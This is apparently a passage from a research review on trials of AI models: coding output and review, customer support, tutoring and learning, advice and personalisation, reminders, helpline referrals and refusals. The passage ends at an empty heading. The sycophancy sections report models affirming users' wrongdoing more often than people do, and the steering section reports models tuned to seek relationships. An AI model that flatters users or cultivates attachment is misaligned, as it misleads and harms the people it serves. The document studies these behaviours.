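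*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, so it was close to a best case. The study uses company records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

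Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. But the tools were not randomly assigned, and much else changed over those months. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is to multiply output by (30/20) / (24/20) = 1.25. This assumes that without AI, the adopter's output would have grown at the same rate as the colleagues' output.

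Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times in pull requests at the level of AI use in April 2026. Starting to use AI brought a jump of about 12%, and most of the rest came as developers kept using it. A trial lasting a few weeks would have measured little more than the jump. But busy developers use AI more, so some of the later growth may have caused heavy use rather than resulted from it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect since adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised the number of pull requests, but much less confident about the size of the increase.

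The researchers also could not tell whether better models had helped. Throughput seemed to rise after each of the three major releases during the study. But when they pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, when none had, they found an equally large rise.

Most of the evidence suggests that developers did not inflate the count of pull requests, although the public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work up would have made pull requests smaller. The increase was especially large for new features and bug fixes. Developers did work about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

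Human review did not keep up with output. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. It is somewhat reassuring that the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, but code that nobody understands may take years to cause trouble. In the trade press article *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

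In a wider study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work as far as the customer. They combined public activity on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a present-day comparison group would have included too many people who were quietly using AI. Access trials have the same problem with their comparison groups.

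Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

Economists explain this kind of shrinkage by weak links: if a product needs several steps, the slowest one limits the total. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of AI-assisted work from the stage before, X, and human effort, H. In a simplified version with equal weights, output is

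Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so ρ is −3 and one input can hardly replace the other. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Tripling X while human effort stays the same raises Y to (½ × 3⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. To increase output further, the company would need more reviewers or tools that reduce the need for them.

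Software releases benefit people only if they use them, so the researchers also looked at new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of them, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

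The study by Demirer and colleagues is observational, and people who take up a new coding tool may already be about to start a big project. The researchers found no sign that activity diverged before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check. Their app data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as a script that saves an accountant an hour a week but has no downloads. Even so, the study makes it hard to assume that more code means more useful software.

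### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers, and the agents decided whether to use them. The number of problems they resolved per hour rose by 15% on average. This number is still only a proxy for customer satisfaction, but a much closer one than lines of code are for an app's usefulness.

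Most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. The average gain therefore depends on the mix of agents. If newcomers gained 30% and veterans nothing, a team with equal numbers of each would gain 15%, but a team with one newcomer in ten would gain 3%.

At the company He and colleagues studied, senior engineers gained at least as much from AI as junior ones. This doesn't fit the pattern that the evidence above and METR's first trial might suggest, in which assistants help beginners and hold experts back. The gains did differ clearly with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason. For programmers at least,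 the gain seems to depend more on the kind of work than on seniority.

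## Trials that change one behaviour

The studies of programmers, doctors and support agents compared work with an assistant to work without one. An assistant's developer faces other questions, such as whether the assistant should agree with people less, remember more about them or refuse more requests. These questions call for a behaviour trial, which compares versions of the assistant.

A behaviour trial avoids some of the problems METR had with its programmers. Nobody has to give up an assistant, and participants usually can't tell which version they have, so they have little reason to drop out or look for the other version elsewhere. The hard part is changing one behaviour without changing anything else.

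### Changing a behaviour and checking that it changed

Researchers usually change the behaviour through the system prompt, for instance by telling one version to support the user's view and the other to stay impartial. A model told to disagree may also write longer or colder replies, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Or the instruction may change very little, because the model flatters people anyway. Researchers therefore run a manipulation check, using transcripts or participants' answers to confirm that the versions differed as intended.

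Researchers can test two behaviours in one trial with a factorial design, which assigns each behaviour independently of the other. In an invented example, 800 people talk to an assistant about a quarrel. The assistant is either honest or flattering, and either neutral or warm in tone. Each of the four combinations gets 200 people, who then rate how willing they are to apologise, from 1 to 7.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
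|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Flattering | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Flattery lowers the average by 1.2 points, from 5.0 to 3.8. Warmth lowers it by 0.2 points, from 4.5 to 4.3. All 800 people contribute to both estimates, so the researchers don't need a separate trial for each behaviour. They can also estimate the interaction, which is how far the effect of one behaviour depends on the other. Flattery lowers the average by 1.0 points in a neutral tone and by 1.4 in a warm one, an interaction of −0.4.

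Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. The estimate compares two differences, each based on half the participants, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many to detect one that is half as large. A factorial trial that finds no significant interaction may have been too small to detect one.

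### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models sided with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every poster was, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Across this and two other sets of prompts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For the other two sets, the researchers counted only replies that took a clear side. On general advice questions, these made up a median of 885 of the 3,027 replies per model, so the result doesn't show how often models affirm users across all their replies.

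Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or a critical assistant for eight turns. The table shows how the affirmed group differed from the criticised group on scales from 1 to 7.

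| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the conflict included actions such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effect on people discussing their own lives was about a third of the largest effect in the imagined conflicts, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.75 to −0.22) still excluded zero. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but participants wrote these letters for researchers.

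The first two experiments were factorial. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how people judged the conflict or how much flattery affected them. Labelling the reply as human or AI did not significantly change their judgements either. Participants trusted replies labelled as AI less, but flattery swayed them about as much as when the label said human.

People also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were about 13% more inclined to come back. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had shown a similar preference, but Cheng and colleagues measured both the preference and a downside in the same people.

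The main weakness is that the trials had no neutral version, so they can't separate the harm done by flattery from the benefit of criticism. In the live chats, the affirmed group scored 0.49 points, or about 10%, lower than the criticised group, which implies averages of about 4.4 and 4.9. A neutral assistant might have left people at 4.9, which would mean flattery caused the whole difference, or at 4.4, which would mean criticism did. In the second case, a developer who merely stopped an assistant from flattering people would change nothing. The researchers had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

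They also heard only one side of each conflict in the live chats. Some participants may have been right to stand firm, and being more willing to apologise might not benefit them.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the randomised experiments establish a causal link but questions the human baseline. He argues, as quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, that highly rated online comments may not capture real social life, in which people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues reply, under the same title, that no single baseline fits an assistant that people use as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline, and judgments from paid online raters gave similar results. The dispute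 affects the claim that models flatter more than people do, but not the experiments' results, because the experiments compare one assistant with another.

### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Cheng and Lee, have since added the missing neutral version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five preregistered studies, all using GPT-4o. A prompt alone could not make the model neutral because it tended to agree by default, so the researchers used a second call to a language model to remove validating phrases from each reply before the participant saw it.

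The longest study split 1,364 American adults into four groups for three weeks. Three groups held 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging assistant, and the fourth had no assistant. The researchers picked topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Participants who used the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Their preference for asking friends and family for advice, rather than the assistant, was also 0.37 points weaker.

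These effects are small. Only one of the study's four primary outcomes, where people would seek advice, showed a significant effect. Sycophancy did not measurably change how well people felt understood by others, how intellectually humble they were or how they rated themselves against the average person. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although the team had preregistered it and corrected for multiple comparisons. Three weeks of sycophancy produced a worrying sign that another trial should try to reproduce, but much less change than the experiments on single conversations might suggest.

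The 2,405-person experiments had no neutral version of the assistant, but another study, with 1,099 people, did. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism may have produced part of the gap in the 2,405-person experiments. It does not establish this, because people can become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

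Giving users a choice did not solve the problem either. Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Advice that people say they followed

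Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested three behaviours at once. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. In eight of the nine groups, participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. These groups formed a 2 × 2 × 2 design:

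- a safety-oriented prompt based on psychological therapies, or a minimal one
- instructions to give actionable advice, or general advice
- access to personal details the participant had supplied, or no access

The ninth group chatted with GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. GPT-4o had given the hobby group advice too, at a rate of roughly four suggestions for every ten exchanges. The advice conversations therefore raised the reported rate by about 16 percentage points. These figures are self-reported, and some people will say they followed advice because they think the researchers hope they did. Comparing the groups helps correct for this, since the hobby group had much the same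 reason to exaggerate.

Even the 16-point difference cannot be attributed to a single behaviour, because the hobby group differed from the others in both topic and instructions. Comparisons among the eight advice groups test single behaviours. Personalisation raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the interval for the difference only just excluded zero. Neither making the advice actionable nor adding the safety prompt had a clear effect on whether people followed it.

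The safety prompt did not detectably reduce harmful advice either, and Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited impact on safety. But a separate model checked every reply and had harmful ones regenerated, so participants never received the replies that the safety prompt was supposed to prevent. The trial was also unlikely to detect even a large reduction, because the checking model caught potentially harmful replies in only 22 people's conversations. If the safety prompt had halved the risk, about 15 of those people might have been in the group without the prompt and 7 in the group with it, and chance alone could easily produce such a split.

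Straight after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Personalised advice left people slightly better off than unpersonalised advice, but no better off than talking about hobbies.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but people in the hobby group who followed a suggestion improved at least as much. Without that comparison group, the first result would have looked like proof that the advice worked. Doing almost anything they have planned may be good for people, or people who feel better may get more done. The trial had no group without a conversation, so it cannot show whether either kind of chat is better than none.

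### Memory and personal details

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, looked at personalisation more closely. Participants discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the assistant kept no information between sessions. In another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and in a third group it received a profile that a model had written from a long questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 992 finished all five and stayed in the analysis.

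In the manipulation check, both personalised groups rated their assistant as much more tailored to them than the group without personalisation did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. Yet they felt no closer to it than that group did, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the assistant, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove several of the changes they saw more than personalisation did.

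The trial randomised personalisation but not exposure, because every participant had the same five sessions. The rise over the week is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and people may have got better at using the chatbot or grown used to the questionnaire. Other trials show how uncertain such trends are. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt increasingly understood by the assistant over three weeks, but the same feeling declined in a four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, described below. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to one session and others to five.

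The null results for personalisation also don't rule out effects smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. The team planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect an effect of that size reliably, but ended with about 330.

A trial meant to change one behaviour can easily change another by accident, and readers may then attribute the result to the wrong one. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the assistant's advice than the third group. Memory could not explain this in the memory group, because the assistant had nothing to remember yet. It did already have instructions on how to personalise its replies, and the researchers suspect that these made the difference.

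How a developer personalises an assistant may matter too. After the study, the group whose assistant had memory and the group whose assistant had no personalisation were both less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before, but the group whose assistant used a questionnaire profile was not. The researchers suggest that an assistant working from a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. This is a guess that a trial could test.

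### Assistants that seek a relationship

A prompt can tell a model to be friendlier but gives little control over how much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a way to set the dose. As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a list of their own, called a steering vector, that pushes these numbers towards warmth, self-disclosure and other ways of building a relationship. With h for the model's original numbers and v for the vector, the steered model uses

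h′ = h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is intensely personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Unlike a prompt, the vector is hard for users to override by asking the model to behave differently. In a separate check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed coherent.

The main trial assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses of a steered Llama 3.1 model. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The design also varied whether they discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

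At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the distant ones had risen. An A/B test that ended after one conversation would have overstated the lasting gap nearly threefold.

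The results for attachment were different. Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, a pattern also seen in addiction. They classified 23% of all participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less, and estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more would fit this profile. Their term "dependency" is stronger than the measurement supports, because "wanting" here means sadness when a conversation ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

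Appeal and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. A trial that compared only the ordinary model with the most extreme one might have found little effect and made relationship-seeking look harmless. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at about λ = 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would move it towards the peak.

After a month, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimate 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects over a month. They do not rule out harm to a few vulnerable people or harm that develops over years. Because everyone in the trial had an assistant, the trial does not show whether having one helps.

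### Reminders and break prompts

Some behaviours are meant to protect users from the assistant. Laws in New York and California require certain chatbots to remind people regularly that the chatbot is not human. In California, operators of companion chatbots must show minors this reminder at least every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break.

Most people already know they are talking to a machine, so reminding them may not make them less attached to it, as intended. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial of about 1,500 people who discussed policy with a chatbot, 98% of those who saw no label knew they had been talking to an AI. A more informative message, which disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, did reduce persuasion. A message probably has a better chance of working if it tells people something new. Cheng and colleagues' second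 experiment is consistent with this, since the AI label lowered trust in the reply but did not weaken the effect of flattery.

Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does not seem to prevent attachment either. Namvarpour and Chang (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied teenagers who relied heavily on companion chatbots. The teenagers felt guilt, grief or distress despite this knowledge. These are users' own accounts, so they can't show whether reminders would have made the distress less common.

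Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders can do harm, in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They say people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and become more attached. For someone isolated, it could also spoil the only conversation that feels supportive. They fear that, in the worst case, a person might want to leave this world to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) also warns that repeated reminders might hurt people who get real support from a companion.

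Each step of this argument is plausible, but the argument is no better tested than the reasoning behind the laws. One last message cannot show that a reminder would have made things worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and they expect reminders to do more harm in emotional conversations than in ordinary ones. A factorial trial would have to be large to detect that difference, because it is an interaction between the reminder and the kind of conversation.

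Designs for break prompts are easier to find than measured benefits. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists one that interrupts people after 20 minutes and asks whether they want to leave or continue. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a related idea, a browser extension that warns users about risks while they chat with ChatGPT or Claude. The study compared about a week in which participants saw the warnings with another week. The paper acknowledges that differences between the weeks might reflect changes in what people were using the chatbot for, and that it did not establish any change in behaviour beyond the chat.

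A factorial trial could separate the effects of the two messages that California's law combines, by randomly assigning users to get neither message, the reminder, the break prompt or both. Where the law requires the messages, a developer could still vary their timing and wording. The trial should also measure what happens after the session in which a message appears, because someone who closes the chat at midnight may open it again ten minutes later. Total use that night would be a better proxy than use in that session, and sleep would be a better one than either.

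### Helpline referrals

Researchers can now measure in detail how assistants refer people to help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how chatbots respond when a simulated user with suicidal thoughts declines a suggestion to seek help. Its main outcome is the number of refusals, from 0 to 10, after which the chatbot still recommends outside help. The study also records whether the chatbot names a specific service, asks about the user's safety and asks what stops them from seeking help. These all measure the assistant's behaviour, so a chatbot that still recommends help after ten refusals gets the highest score for persistence, even though a real person might have left the conversation after the third.

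The invented helpline example assumed that 10% of people who read a referral would call. Figures from the Dutch suicide prevention helpline suggest that this was not too low. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 3,800 people a month complete the helpline's online test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people were already on the helpline's website, and some who visit the page may not call.

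A behaviour trial can test whether a better referral helps while still giving everyone a referral. The protocol for the Dutch trial, also called *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, describes one such approach, in which some people also get a short, automated intervention that addresses their reasons for not making contact. The idea comes from an earlier trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues on Koko, a mental health app. People who got the additional intervention in that trial were 23% more likely to say they had used a crisis service. If 10% of people would otherwise have called, a 23% increase would bring that to 12.3%. In the invented example, the same increase would raise the number of people who got help because of a referral from 27 to about 33.

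Even when someone calls a crisis line, the call may not help them. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, a study with 74 participants, 25 had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.12 out of 5. The most common reason for not wanting to use one in future was the belief that it would not help. The rating understates how helpful crisis lines are in general, because people who had received lasting help from a call would be less likely to be in a study of suicide risk. But the people in such a study are also the ones an assistant most needs to reach, and repeating a crisis line's phone number gives them no new reason to call.

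### Refusals

Refusing a dangerous request is meant to keep people from getting hurt, but a refusal can usually prevent only the harm that the answer would have added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask an assistant for help with something harmful. If it answers, 20 of them succeed. Without any assistant, 18 would still succeed by using a search engine or a library. Refusing all 1,000 therefore prevents two successes, or one if half of them get the answer from another assistant. A refusal might occasionally prevent more by making someone reconsider.

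Refusing also denies answers to people with harmless reasons for asking. Whether that is justified depends on how bad the harm is. Preventing two cases in a thousand may not justify refusing questions about picking locks, but it would justify refusing many harmless requests if each case could kill thousands of people.

An access trial can estimate that upper limit. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for novices in biology, using models from mid-2025. They randomly assigned 153 people to attempt laboratory tasks with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. With the models, 5.2% completed the central set of tasks, compared with 6.6% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the models add nothing or that refusals are pointless.

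The numbers are too small for that. The percentages correspond to about four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. The difference of −1.4 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8 points by the usual formula, which is only approximate with so few successes. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 9 points lower with the models to 6 points higher, and a true gain of 6 points would nearly double the novices' success rate. The trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't rule out one that would matter for a dangerous task, and it didn't test the stronger models released since.

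## Learning and skill, tested without the assistant

The biology trial measured what novices could do with access to language models. People who pay for lessons usually want the learner to manage later without help. These two outcomes can move in opposite directions. For example, a pupil who copies twenty correct solutions gets full marks for practice but may learn nothing.

Researchers use a withdrawal test to separate how much an assistant helps with the work from how it affects learning. They randomly assign some learners to practise with an assistant and others to practise without one, then give everyone the same test with no assistant. The gap between the groups' practice scores measures the help with the work, and the gap in test scores measures the effect on learning.

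*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) compared 75 students who got an AI support system early in a university course on mathematical proof with 78 who had to wait. While the second group waited, the early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for previous marks. That advantage did not appear on a midterm that everyone sat without AI, where the early group averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that was not statistically significant.

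### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

The best known test of learning after an assistant is withdrawn took place at a large secondary school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising maths (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024, published in PNAS in 2025). Some pupils had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, in four 90-minute sessions. Afterwards they sat an exam without help.

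| Compared with the control group | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | no clear difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group's average. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the exam results to −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. The control group's standard deviation was 0.277, so GPT Base lowered pupils' scores by about 0.19 × 0.277 ≈ 0.05, or five marks in a hundred. If that is 17% of the control average, the control group scored about 31% and the GPT Base group about 26%.

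Practice scores were therefore a bad guide even to whether GPT Base helped or harmed learning. A school relying on them would have chosen GPT Base over the textbook, although the textbook pupils learned more.

The trial also compared two versions of an assistant, so it tested the effect of the assistant's behaviour as well as access to it. GPT Tutor avoided nearly all of the harm, but it had teacher input as well as instructions to give hints, so the trial can't show that the hints alone made the difference. Students who used GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than those who used the textbook, even though it more than doubled their practice scores.

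### After the chatbot is switched off

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also give up sooner after AI help is removed. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three trials of about 13 to 15 minutes each. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

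The second trial repeated this with a pretest, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows the results on the last three problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Correct: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the gap between the groups. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, because weak participants with the chatbot could pass by copying. The control group's average therefore came only from people who had solved at least three problems without the chatbot. In the second trial, the researchers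 used the pretest to exclude people before anyone had help. They also gave the control group a sidebar that disappeared, in case losing it was itself off-putting. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the gap in skipping was not.

The evidence for lost accuracy is better than the evidence for lost persistence. The loss of persistence was significant in only two of the three trials, and one of those two was flawed. Skipping is also an odd measure of persistence here, because someone paid a flat fee may skip a sum if they see no reason to do it, and might try much harder in an exam that counted.

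In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so this difference is not strong evidence that hints help. The remaining 12% said they had not used the chatbot at all, and they solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the control group. Since both had practised without help, the non-users were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, even though the short pretest had found no significant difference between the groups. The people who asked for hints may have been better to begin with too.

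Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted until the next day. Their results fit people having practised less at least as well as they fit damage to the mind.

### Programmers learning a new library

Working adults also have to learn, often under time pressure. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 experienced Python programmers two tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone had 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

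In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

In the main study, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The largest gap was on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

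The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the group without AI in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The time limit may have reduced the measured difference, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
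|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as programmers without AI, and were nearly as quick as those who delegated everything. The 86% comes from two people. Participants chose their own approach, as with the hints in Liu and colleagues' trial, so those who asked good conceptual questions may already have understood more. These rows suggest behaviours to test in a trial, but they are weak evidence that an assistant that insisted on explanations would produce the same scores.

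### Trials in which unaided scores rose

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about two thirds of those did, mostly to have concepts explained. The control group had the web and Wikipedia. On a test straight afterwards, without any resources, the group with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points above its 50.0%, though this gap was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

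The later test, held a week after the first, is more reliable because nobody broke the rules. In the first test, more students in the AI group broke the rules, and excluding the rule-breakers reduces the estimated effect from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identify rule-breaking.

Students' impressions would have been a poor substitute for either test. Those who worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points.

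Google has reported gains in ordinary schools. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by its LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a preregistered trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons. Their pupils scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than pupils who had standard lessons.

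The trial's registration, Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2026), *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, shows that the same teachers taught both kinds of class, so an unusually good teacher would not raise the results of only one group. But teachers may have prepared more carefully for the lessons with the new tool, or used ideas from it in their other classes. Google was also testing its own product, so an independent trial would add a lot to the evidence.

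Two British trials are encouraging but weaker. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, involved 165 pupils. Pupils who chatted with an AI tutor supervised by human tutors solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that an AI platform improved written answers in GCSE science (exams English pupils take at about 16) more than ordinary revision did. But pupils dropped out, the follow-up was short, and the platform's maker paid for the evaluation. According to the paper, the result needs to be replicated before anyone claims that the platform works.

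### Why the results differ

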